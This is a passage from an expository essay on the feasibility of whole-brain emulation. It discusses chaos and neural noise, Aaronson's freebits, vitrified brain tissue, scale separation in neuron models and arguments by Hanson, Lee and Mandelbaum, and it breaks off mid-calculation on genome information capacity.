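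The roadmap also suggests that brain emulation might keep failing for no apparent reason. Researchers might measure every input to a small circuit and find that their model still gave the wrong output. To suggest a rule that a computer cannot reproduce, the error would have to be larger than the noise, follow a pattern, recur in other laboratories and persist as modellers added detail down to the molecules. Even then, an unknown ion channel or chemical signal would be a more likely explanation, and researchers would have to rule those out first.

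Penrose's theory suggests a more direct search, in which physicists would first look for collapses at the time ħ/E_G in an isolated object outside the brain. If they found any, biologists would need to detect the same collapses in the tubulin of living neurons and show that the collapses change when the neurons fire. They would also need evidence that the outcomes followed neither the probabilities of standard quantum mechanics nor any other rule that a program could carry out. Without that evidence, they would have found a new physical process in the brain that a computer might still be able to simulate.

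## Whether noise, chaos and lost activity prevent a faithful copy

Even if a computer can carry out every rule the brain follows, it still needs a starting state, which the roadmap writes as x(0). This state includes lasting features, such as which cells connect and how strongly, and features that change within milliseconds, such as voltages and the amount of transmitter in each synapse. Any measurement of the lasting features will contain errors. Most of the fast-changing ones are lost before anyone can measure them, because the scans that show single synapses across a whole brain require dead tissue.

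### How a small error grows

In a chaotic system, the distance d between two nearly identical starting states at first grows exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

where λ is a positive number that sets the speed. The growth stops once the two states differ as much as any two states of the system typically do.

A one-line rule can produce this. It doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. The table shows the results of repeating the rule from two starting values that differ by one part in a million.

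| Step | First value | Second value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.100001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.200032 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.401024 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.832768 | 0.032768 |
| 18 | 0.4 | 0.662144 | 0.262144 |

After 18 steps, the first value is almost useless for predicting the second. Reducing the initial measurement error a thousandfold would delay the divergence by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

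Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, because even a system of three neurons can become chaotic. Nobody knows a single rate at which chaos would make small errors grow across a whole brain. If errors doubled every 10 milliseconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, an error of one part in a million of a value would grow as large as the value itself in a fifth of a second.

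### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

The best-known measurement of the effect of one extra spike comes from the rat barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from single neurons there in living animals and estimated that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it contacts. Each of those cells is unlikely to fire in response, but a cortical neuron contacts a great many of them. The researchers also detected a rise in local firing after a single spike when they recorded from a neuron and its neighbours at the same time.

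If each of those 28 spikes caused another 28, there would be 784 in the next round and nearly 22,000 in the one after. Activity in the cortex doesn't grow like this, partly because some of the cells that fire are inhibitory and suppress spikes elsewhere. Total activity can stay steady while the pattern of which cells fire, and when, changes completely. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes one arrangement that would allow this, in which neurons that receive many connections tend to send out few.

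Houweling and Brecht tested whether a single neuron can affect what an animal does. *What do single neurons in the rat’s brain contribute to movement* describes their method. They held the heads of awake rats still and trained the rats to break an infrared beam with the tongue when they detected small electrical pulses in the barrel cortex. Once the rats could detect weak pulses, the experimenters mixed in trials in which they stimulated only one neuron, making it fire about 14 spikes. *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (2008) reports that this induced a response in 5 per cent of trials on average. Excitatory neurons produced only a weak bias towards responding, while inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects. Reaction times were long and varied a lot.

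*Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) suggests that the choice of neuron matters, since strong activity in one highly sensitive cell could improve detection of a touch. Both results come from rats waiting for a faint sensation, and the 2008 effect required a burst of spikes. They make it plausible that a stray event in one cell sometimes changes a close decision, but they don't show that most decisions depend on such events.

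### A course the brain could have taken

It is reasonable to require that a copy follow a course the original might have followed. These effects would rule out a faithful copy if it had to produce the same spikes as the original from the moment of copying, but the original could not meet that standard either. Suppose someone could return a rat's brain to an earlier state, with one ion channel open that had been closed. If the open channel made a neuron fire, the brain would soon produce a different pattern of spikes from the first time, but it would still be the same rat's brain.

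London and colleagues calculated that the amplification of stray spikes makes a neuron's voltage swing randomly by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts. These swings carry no information about the outside world. To work reliably despite that much noise, a brain must either use firing rates, meaning how often cells fire, or produce large, sudden voltage changes that stand out from the noise. Such changes were very rare in their recordings, so they favoured firing rates. If they are right, a brain already has to work without exact control of its spikes, and a copy would have to as well.

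Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a "softer" criterion, that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, but they don't turn it into a test. To do so, researchers could present the same stimulus to an animal many times, run the model just as often with different random numbers, and compare the two sets of responses. The model would pass if its responses differed from the animal's no more than the animal's differed from each other. The comparison would have to include how much responses vary and which cells fire together, since a model can get every average right and still behave unlike any living animal.

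The tolerance will be too loose if experimenters count as noise the variation in an animal's responses that comes from moving its whiskers differently or becoming less alert. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, tracked whisker movements while recording from mice. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in periods lasting milliseconds after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable because a cell can only fire whole spikes. A neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per touch varies least if it fires one spike on 70 per cent of touches and none on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Purely random (Poisson) firing at the same average would give 0.7. A simulation of these cells would need a tight tolerance, even if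 cells elsewhere in the cortex allow a looser one.

The test also depends on which features of the spikes matter. A model could shift spikes by many milliseconds without harm only if firing rates were all that mattered. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* cites a finding that the time of the first spike improved the decoding of whisker stimuli by 44 per cent over spike counts, but *Temporal response patterns of Layer 4 rat barrel cortex neurons* describes the choice between count and timing as still under debate. Until neuroscientists settle the question, a careful modeller would try to match both.

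A model can meet the criterion at every synapse and still fail it for the neuron as a whole. Imagine a neuron with 10,000 equal inputs, each of which fluctuates independently by 10 per cent. The fluctuations mostly cancel, so the total varies by only about 0.1 per cent. If the model makes every input 1 per cent too strong, the error is only a tenth of the noise in any single input. But these errors do not cancel, so the total is off by 1 per cent, ten times its natural variation.

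Errors in the starting state are less worrying than errors in constants such as synaptic strengths. A wrong starting voltage changes the exact sequence of activity, but within a second or so it may make no difference to the kind of activity the model produces. A wrong synaptic strength has an effect every time a signal arrives. Climate modellers can correctly predict how often it rains in April without predicting the rain on a particular day, provided their equations and constants are good. A brain model needs good constants for the same reason.

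### Aaronson's argument from quantum states

The reply assumes that a computer can substitute random numbers for the brain's noise. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores one way this might be false. He asks whether anyone could ever copy or predict a particular person, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer or that it does anything uncomputable. He begins with the no-cloning theorem.

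The theorem says that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a machine copies a qubit in state 0 to give the pair 00, and copies a qubit in state 1 to give 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a combination of 0 and 1 follows from what it does to each:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two genuine copies of the original would instead be in the state

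(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

The machine's two qubits always agree when measured, whereas two true copies would disagree half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the original. Measuring the original first does not help, because the measurement generally changes it.

By itself this is harmless to brain emulation, since random numbers can stand in for any states that follow known odds. Aaronson therefore adds what he calls Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty so deep that nobody can even assign probabilities. He imagines quantum states, "freebits", that have travelled undisturbed since the early universe and whose values no earlier record determines. Some might reach a brain, carried by ordinary light for instance, and affect what a person does. For this to prevent a faithful copy, several things would have to be true:

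- Such states exist, and physics gives no odds for them.
- They influence events like the opening of a sodium channel, and the brain amplifies those events into a decision fast enough to matter.
- The brain has no layer at which the microscopic details stop mattering except as noise. A computer chip has one, since its logic ignores the jostling of individual electrons.

The experiments in barrel cortex provide evidence only about the amplification, and they begin with a whole spike, which involves vast numbers of ions. They don't show whether a single photon or molecule often determines if a spike occurs. There is no evidence for the first condition. The freebit proposal doesn't require the long-lived superpositions in neurons that the microtubule theory needs, because a freebit only has to have one small effect before it is lost.

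Aaronson considers the objection that the weather would have free will too, since it is also chaotic and would amplify the same states. He accepts that this kind of unpredictability could not be sufficient for free will. In another objection, a digital mind takes its random numbers from a gerbil in a box. The gerbil may be impossible to copy, but anyone could replace it with another source of random numbers and keep the mind. Aaronson's argument applies to people only if a person's character cannot be separated from the noise in their cells in a similar way. He says he remains sceptical of the whole picture himself.

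Even if he were right, a functional copy could still be possible. Whatever random numbers the program used in place of the freebits, the result would be something the person might have done. But nobody could check whether the program chose each option as often as the person would have, because the person's choices would have no odds to compare with the program's. How much this matters depends on how many decisions depend on freebits. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could still predict most decisions.

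Gidney (2016), in *Eve's Quantum Clone Computer*, argues more directly against the appeal to no-cloning. The theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state but allows moving one. In his thought experiment, someone moves a brain's quantum state into a quantum computer, runs it, and records every measurement the brain makes on its own contents. Information can affect behaviour only by interacting with something, and each interaction reveals a little about the state. In time the operator may know the state well enough to prepare duplicates. Gidney notes in an earlier post that the process never finishes if new unknown states keep arriving, or if the brain remains entangled with something outside the computer, such as another brain. Aaronson's freebits would supply such new states. The scheme is hopelessly impractical, but it shows that the no-cloning theorem alone doesn't settle whether a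 brain can be copied.

### Starting again after silence

Chemical fixation, which locks tissue in place before scanning, ends all electrical activity, so the builders of a model based on the scan have to choose its starting voltages. If long-term memories existed only as continuing patterns of activity, fixation would erase them.

Surgery provides good evidence that losing the brain's ongoing activity need not prevent a faithful copy. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient, often to around 20 °C, and stop the blood flow while they repair the heart or a major artery. Electrical activity at the scalp disappears, yet patients can wake with their old memories and skills. The procedure does carry a risk of brain damage, which rises with its length. Coma and general anaesthesia are weaker evidence, because neurons usually keep firing in both. Very deep anaesthesia can flatten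 the scalp recording, but the recording sums the activity of many cells, so a flat one doesn't prove that every cell has stopped firing.

German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, went much further by stopping the molecules themselves. Vitrification turns the fluid in tissue into a glass, avoiding the ice crystals that destroy synaptic connections. The experimenters cut slices of adult mouse brain, 0.35 millimetres thick, that included the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They replaced much of the water with protective solvents in steps, cooled the slices to −196 °C, and stored them for between 10 minutes and 7 days. They had to rewarm the slices quickly, at about 80 °C per second, to keep ice from forming.

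After rewarming, neurons fired, synapses passed signals, and spontaneous synaptic events occurred as often as in fresh slices. The slices could also undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation, which many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. At one synapse, the response grew by 58 per cent in fresh slices and by 38 per cent in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but with only eight slices in one group and seven in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. Some cells also needed more current before they fired. Resting oxygen consumption was about a quarter lower than in fresh tissue. It was nearly as low in slices that received the solvents without the deep cooling, so the solvents probably caused most of the drop.

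Whole brains were harder to preserve, and only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue. German and colleagues pumped the solvents through the blood vessels, kept the brains in the skull at −140 °C for up to eight days, and cut slices after rewarming. They left out brains with poor perfusion or no detectable activity, and acknowledge that the published recordings may therefore show the best cases. In those recordings, the hippocampus again showed long-term potentiation, close to the level in controls.

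Activity can thus restart after stopping completely, without anyone restoring the earlier voltages. This is encouraging for a model, which also has to start with no activity under way. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports similar electrical recovery in small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, although the clumps have no past experience to remember.

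No mouse was revived in the vitrification experiment, and nobody tested a memory. New potentiation shows that a synapse can still change, but not that it kept the strength it had acquired before vitrification. German and colleagues found the usual balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals in cells from brains vitrified whole, and took this as a sign that synaptic strengths were not badly distorted. But the balance is a ratio for each cell, and many individual strengths could shift without changing it. The closest thing to a memory test was done on a much smaller animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported in 2015 that the worms retained a learned response to an odour after vitrification and revival.

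These cases share a more basic limit, because the patient, the slice and the worm all restarted with their own molecules still in place. Each synapse kept its receptors, the chemical tags on its proteins and the machinery for making more. A computer model would have only what a scan records or its builders can infer. Survival through a halt in activity is strong evidence that long-term memory does not depend on uninterrupted activity, but it fits equally well with memory being stored in the wiring or in molecules that the scan would miss.

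McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists, and German is a co-author of the survey. Four respondents said that no indirect measure of preservation could convince them that a person's memories had survived. Another wanted experiments showing that preserved connectivity goes together with preserved memory in mammals, but nobody has yet revived a mammal from long-term preservation.

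## Whether cells are a fine enough level of detail

A neuron contains billions of protein molecules, but a cell-level model may keep only its voltage and a list of synaptic strengths. Premise 2 of the argument is that this description is enough to predict what the cell does next. This requires scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among their assumptions.

### A test for scale separation

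Let x be the state of a system in fine detail, and let f be the rule that advances it by one step. Let s be a summary, which turns the fine state into a shorter description, for example by giving a cell's voltage and leaving out its molecules. Scale separation holds for that summary if there is a rule F, working on the summary alone, for which

F(s(x)) ≈ s(f(x))

On the left, a modeller summarises the fine state and then advances the summary. On the right, the modeller advances the fine state first and then summarises the result. The two summaries must agree to within a stated tolerance for every state the system is likely to enter, and must keep agreeing over many steps.

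Suppose two cells hold either 3 and 3 or 1 and 5, and the summary is their total, which is 6 either way. If the fine rule halves each number, the new total is 3 in both cases, so "halve the total" is an exact coarse rule. If the fine rule squares each number, the new totals are 18 and 26, and no coarse rule can get both from 6. Adding the difference between the numbers to the summary would make a coarse rule possible, but the summary would then contain two numbers, as many as the original.

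Sandberg and Bostrom's example of successful scale separation is the laser. Vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a few equations for the growth and decay of the laser's modes (the patterns of light it can sustain) predict the beam accurately. Scale separation also holds in a digital circuit, because its logic treats a range of voltages as the same bit. Their example of failure is turbulence, where they hold that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the smallest eddies. This claim is too strong for some purposes, since engineers can estimate the average drag on a wing using fitted formulas for the small eddies, even though they cannot say where a particular eddy will be. Whether scale separation holds therefore depends partly on what the modeller wants to predict.

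Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale below which details could be left out. They suggest that a simulation might track concentrations instead of individual molecules, or use a simple model of a synapse's effects instead of simulating its chemistry. They think it less likely that a simulation could model the activity of minicolumns, small groups of neurons in the cortex, instead of the neurons themselves.

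### The equations of a neuron

The simplest spiking model is a point neuron, which has one voltage V for the whole cell:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + Σ wⱼaⱼ(t)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The term −g(V − E) pulls the voltage V back towards its resting value E, as ions leak through the membrane. The model multiplies each input j's recent activity aⱼ(t) by a weight wⱼ. The equation does not explain how a spike happens. The model records a spike when V reaches a threshold θ, then resets V to a lower value.

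Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations in 1952 that do explain it:

C dV/dt = I − G_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − G_K n⁴(V − E_K) − G_L(V − E_L)

dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V)m

Two more equations of the same form govern h and n. Here I is the incoming current, Na stands for sodium, K for potassium and L for the leak. Each G is the conductance when every channel is open, and each E is the voltage at which the net flow of that ion stops. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of each type of "gate" that are open. In the formula, a sodium channel has three m gates and one h gate, which open independently, and it conducts only when all four are open. If m = 0.5 and h = 0.6, for example, then 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5 per cent, of the sodium channels conduct.

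A rise in voltage quickly increases m. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage further, producing the upstroke of the spike. More slowly, h falls and n rises, which stops the sodium inflow and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again.

| Quantity | Molecular facts it replaces |
|---|---|
| C | The thickness and composition of the fatty membrane |
| E, E_Na, E_K | Ion concentrations inside and outside the cell, which pumps maintain |
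| m, h, n | The shape of each individual channel protein |
| α, β | The forces that make those proteins change shape |
| θ and the reset (point neuron) | The entire sodium and potassium mechanism |
| wⱼ (point neuron) | Transmitter release, receptors and the synapse's place on the dendrite |

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the rates α and β in their equations to recordings from a squid axon about half a millimetre wide, without knowing what an ion channel was made of. The equations predicted that a spike would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Getting this close without describing the channel proteins is good evidence of scale separation between those proteins and voltage, at least in a very large axon.

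The Hodgkin-Huxley equations assume that channels act independently of each other, that the gates within each channel do too, and that the voltage is uniform across the piece of membrane they describe. The gates in real sodium channels are not independent, since the channels tend to inactivate after they have opened. The equations still produce realistic spikes because the fitted rates compensate for much of the error.

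Even shorter descriptions can reproduce a neuron's firing patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison in which Eugene Izhikevich counted the biological features that various models could reproduce. A basic integrate-and-fire model, which is a point neuron like the one above, reproduced 3, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduced 19. Izhikevich's own model reproduced 21 with only two variables. But he fed current straight into the cell body, so his comparison left out the dendrites.

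### When averaging over channels is safe

The variables m, h and n are averages, and they are reliable only when many channels contribute. If N channels open independently, each with probability p, the number open averages Np and has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). As a fraction of the average, the conductance therefore fluctuates by

√((1 − p)/(Np))

With p = 0.1, the size of the patch of membrane makes a large difference:

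- With 10,000 channels, about 1,000 are open, give or take 30, a fluctuation of 3 per cent.
- With 100 channels, about 10 are open, give or take 3, a fluctuation of 30 per cent.

Thin axons are the hard case for a simulation that stops at the level of cells. Modellers often assume that the squid axon has 60 sodium channels per square micrometre. At that density, a one-micrometre length of axon 0.1 micrometres wide would have only about 19 channels. In axons this thin, a single channel that opens by chance can sometimes start a spike.

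A modeller can account for the random opening and closing of channels without representing the channel proteins in more detail. The program keeps a count of the channels and, at each step, randomly draws how many open or close. The coarse rule predicts the odds of each outcome, and scale separation requires those odds to match the ones the fine rule would give. This fits the criterion that the simulation follow a course the brain could have taken.

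The same difficulty arises in dendritic spines, the tiny bulbs that receive most excitatory synapses in the cortex. A spine of 0.1 femtolitres (a tenth of a cubic micrometre) with a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomoles per litre contains about six free calcium ions, so an equation that treats calcium as a smooth concentration is doubtful. Sandberg and Bostrom report that some chemical networks act as switches with two stable states in larger volumes but become unstable below a femtolitre. They suggest that protein complexes or membranes probably make real synapses more reliable, and that a model might need only the statistics of those complexes.

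### What dendrites add

A point neuron adds up its inputs in the same way wherever they arrive on the cell, so it cannot compute some simple functions. One example is XOR, which requires the cell to fire when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. For the cell to fire on either input alone, each input's weight must exceed the firing threshold. Since the threshold is positive, the two weights together also exceed it, so the cell fires when both inputs are active.

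*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes dendritic channels that respond only within a narrow range of voltages. One input can set off a local spike in the dendrite, but two together push the voltage too high and prevent the spike.

In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much a whole neuron differs from a point neuron by training artificial neural networks to imitate neurons. They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with one hidden unit, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the work.

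They then used a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with realistic dendrites and several kinds of ion channel and synapse. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory type in the cortex. The researchers fed the model random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would spike. Simple networks failed. The first to succeed had seven layers, with 128 channels in each, and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. Other networks with five to eight layers did about as well.

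Most of this depth came from NMDA receptors. These respond to the transmitter glutamate but pass much current only if the membrane's voltage is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether nearby synapses are active. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and adjusted the inputs to keep the firing rate the same, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, though the integrate-and-fire neuron had needed only one unit.

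The seven-layer network scored 0.991 out of 1 for predicting spikes on a measure called the area under the curve. This is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. A high score can still allow many false spikes, because most milliseconds contain no spike. For a cell that fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would add about two false spikes for every real one. The network was also predicting the output of a compartment model, so the experiment shows that a network can compress such a model, but not whether the model left out something important in the living cell.

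The number of layers is also a poor measure of the neuron's complexity, because it depends on the kind of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) fitted the same simulated cell with a different kind of network, whose memory units decay at different speeds. A version that first adds up the inputs on each of several virtual branches made accurate predictions with 8,104 adjustable parameters. Although this result counts against point neurons, it supports scale separation, because a fairly short description replaced thousands of coupled equations.

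A model that fits its data well can still be misleading. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) describes an imaginary neuron with three inputs on each of two branches. Its chance of firing is 6 per cent, plus 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are active. An observer sees only the number of active inputs on each branch, capped at 2. The observer therefore can't tell two active inputs on a branch from three, even though the chance of firing is 6 per cent with two and 46 per cent with three when the other branch is inactive.

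Dehghani compares how much information about firing a simple additive model captures at each scale. The model captures 55 per cent of the information available from all six inputs, 96 per cent of that available from the two branch totals, and 100 per cent of that available from their average at the cell body. It appears to improve because the coarser measurements contain less information. By the last step, 85 per cent of the six inputs' information about firing has been lost. A cell-level model that fits a recording well may therefore be missing whatever the recording left out.

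Such a model can fail when the inputs change. In Dehghani's example, each input is active half the time, independently of the others. When one branch reads 2 and the other is quiet, the best prediction is a 16 per cent chance of firing. If the three inputs later start firing together, that chance rises to 46 per cent. A modeller should therefore test a neuron model on input patterns unlike those used to fit it. Beniaguev and his colleagues did this, and their seven-layer network still performed well, although the inputs again came from a simulation.

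Matching one isolated cell also doesn't show how errors would build up in a network. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) notes that most work on trainable neuron models with both dendrites and rich internal dynamics has dealt with single neurons. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews models and argues that separate compartments within a neuron can give a synapse its own error signal, which guides how the synapse changes. If brains learn this way, a model without compartments could produce the right spikes at first but then learn incorrectly from them.

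### Hanson's argument from signal processing

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, gives a general reason to expect simple models of brain cells to work. His argument in *Signal Mappers Decouple* runs as follows:

- A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs.
- Any physical processor has far more ways to vary than the signals do. Its temperature changes, for instance, and its molecules jostle.
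- If those variations leaked into the signals, the relation would break down. A working processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate, or "decoupled", from the rest of its physics.
- Natural selection has shaped brains to process signals for millions of years, so brain cells should be decoupled too.

An emulation would then need only the signals and the rules that connect them. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson adds that much of a cell's complexity serves other purposes, such as reproduction and defence. He also says researchers have emulated parts of the brain that handle the first stages of sight and hearing, where the cells' contribution seems fairly simple.

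As further evidence, he notes that people can take a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters and still do most of what their jobs require. When he wrote, about 200,000 people had artificial ears, which replaced the ear's function without copying its physics.

The journalist Timothy Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that nobody could make a working copy of a brain in software. He thought computers are easy to emulate because their designers specified which details matter, whereas a brain has no specification. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, adds that artificial ears are a poor example, because engineers had known for a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. They built the device from an understanding of its purpose, without scanning an ear. The criticism is fair, because nobody has a similar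 understanding of most of the brain.

Lee's own example was protein folding, where biologists knew the parts and the rules but could not compute the result. The example is weaker now, because from 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins with close to experimental accuracy. But AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding step by step, so its success is in prediction rather than emulation. Hanson replied to Lee that proteins and weather do not exist to process signals, so there is no reason to expect decoupling in them.

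The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), dismissed the theories behind the argument as "eccentric tautologies". Calling the brain a signal processor does not prove that it is built like an engineered one, so the argument depends on the claim about natural selection. That claim suggests that the brain has far fewer relevant variables than physical ones, but it does not show that those variables are properties of whole cells, so it supports a weaker conclusion than premise 2. Hanson himself says that nobody knows how many relevant variables there are.

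The evidence from drugs and injury also fits Hanson's goal, machines that can replace human workers, better than it fits the goal of emulating a particular person. Hanson thinks the equivalent of people on mild drugs would do, but an emulation of a particular person would have to meet a stricter standard. A living brain can also adjust to a drug or recover from a blow, while a model with the wrong equations has the same error in every cell, all the time.

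### Mandelbaum's objection

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws nearly the opposite lesson from drugs. He doubts that copying a person's connectome would copy their psychology, because that would mean differences below the level of neurons had no psychological effect. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts.

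Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation must accept either that the mind depends on functions below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, or that consciousness requires the biological material itself. In the first case, an emulation would need much more data. The second claim is separate from whether a model could reproduce the brain's behaviour.

The objection succeeds against a bare wiring diagram, but it is much weaker against the roadmap, whose level 5 already includes the effects of neuromodulators and whose level 6 adds transmitter concentrations. If a drug changes behaviour by binding to a receptor, the model needs a variable for that receptor's activity, but it does not necessarily have to track each molecule of the drug.

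Mandelbaum also says that modelling the brain in finer detail than neurons means giving up non-organicism, the assumption that modellers can do without a theory of the whole brain. This seems mistaken, because modellers can still work from the parts and their interactions, even though a finer model needs more measurements and computing. He is right that these requirements could rise steeply if the necessary variables turned out to be numerous and very small.

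### Memory inside cells

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that the brain stores learned facts in molecules inside neurons. An animal that learns that food arrives 20 seconds after a tone has in effect stored a number. Gallistel doubts that changes in synaptic strength could store numbers in a form the brain can later use in calculations. He has suggested that the brain may store them in RNA or a similar molecule.

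The experiment most often cited in support concerns Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues worked with ferrets whose higher brain areas they had disconnected. They stimulated the fibres that carry ordinary input to a Purkinje cell and then, a fixed fraction of a second later, the fibre that carries its teaching signal. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right time after the ordinary input began.

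Johansson's team gave the cell an input with no changing pattern and used a drug to block the inhibitory neurons nearby, and the learned timing remained. This suggests that the cell itself measures the delay, rather than learning to pick out the right moment from a changing pattern of signals from other neurons, which is the usual explanation. A standard point neuron could not measure the delay itself, because its only memory of past input is a voltage that soon decays.

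The result is a serious problem for models that put all learning into synaptic weights, but less of a problem for scale separation. If a cell has learned one delay, a model may need only one more number for that cell and a rule for changing it. Distinguishing 100 delays takes less than 7 bits. The experiment did not identify the molecules responsible or show that other kinds of neuron store facts in this way. Gallistel's broader proposal would matter most for scanning. If cells kept long records in the sequence of a molecule like RNA, someone copying a particular brain would have to read those sequences as well as map its synapses.

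### Whether the brain separates hardware from software

The essay *Is the mind a program?* argues that the brain probably has no level of detail at which a model can safely stop. It mainly disputes the claim that a practical simulation would have the same conscious experience as the original brain, but much of its argument applies to function too. A workable summary of the brain has to be simple enough to run and also "causally closed", meaning that its future can be predicted without lower-level detail, or F(s(x)) ≈ s(f(x)). The essay argues that each detail a modeller adds is influenced by others, which then have to be added too, until the model is no longer simple.

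It gives three evolutionary reasons to expect this. First, computers separate software from hardware so that different machines can run the same program, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. Second, the separation uses extra energy, and specialised chips without it can be up to 10,000 times more efficient. Third, natural selection produces new functions by modifying what already exists, in many places.

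A circuit can evidently rely on physical effects that a diagram of its logic would leave out. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. Some components had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked badly when he disabled them. It also performed worse on a different part of the chip.

But Thompson had tested his candidate circuits on one chip in steady conditions, whereas brains evolved in conditions that varied a great deal. Neurons have different numbers of channels in each animal, and they replace their proteins throughout its life. A circuit that depended on the exact arrangement of its molecules would rarely work in the next generation. This makes it more likely that brains don't depend on the finest details, though they could still depend on things that vary less, such as the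 average concentration of an ion.

Beniaguev offers another reply, which he describes as a loosely grounded intuition. A design with clear boundaries between its parts may be less efficient today but easier to improve, because one part can change without upsetting the rest. He sees the spike as such a boundary, since nearly all neurons communicate by spikes, however much they differ internally.

The essay's empirical case is a list of things that can influence neurons' firing, including glia, temperature, blood flow and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. One commenter replied that these influences may only be sources of error, and that the essay needed to show that they play a major role in the brain's computation. The author answered that, with so many mechanisms that might matter, at least one probably does.

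A calculation with invented figures helps test that answer. Suppose there are 20 candidate mechanisms, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being essential. The chance that at least one is essential is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, so a model that left them all out would probably fail. But the expected number of essential mechanisms is only two, and adding two might be manageable unless each depended on many more. The two sides disagree about how quickly the list of necessary additions would end.

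Researchers can test whether cell-level detail is enough by replacing a living cell with a model and checking whether the rest of the circuit responds as if its input were unchanged. Attila Szücs and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2000 on neurons from the small network that controls part of a lobster's stomach. They connected an electronic neuron with only a few variables to living neurons whose rhythm had broken down, and with suitable connections the normal rhythm returned. But they had tuned the connections by hand, and the circuit only had to produce a rhythm. A replacement in the cortex would also have to respond to new inputs and learn from them.

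## Whether the wiring can be copied, and function read from it

Premise 3 of the argument is that researchers can read from brain tissue the information a cell-level model needs. How much they have to read from each individual brain depends on how much of its structure general rules determine.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, rounds this up to a gigabyte and compares it with the space needed to list a brain's connections. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse takes

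log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

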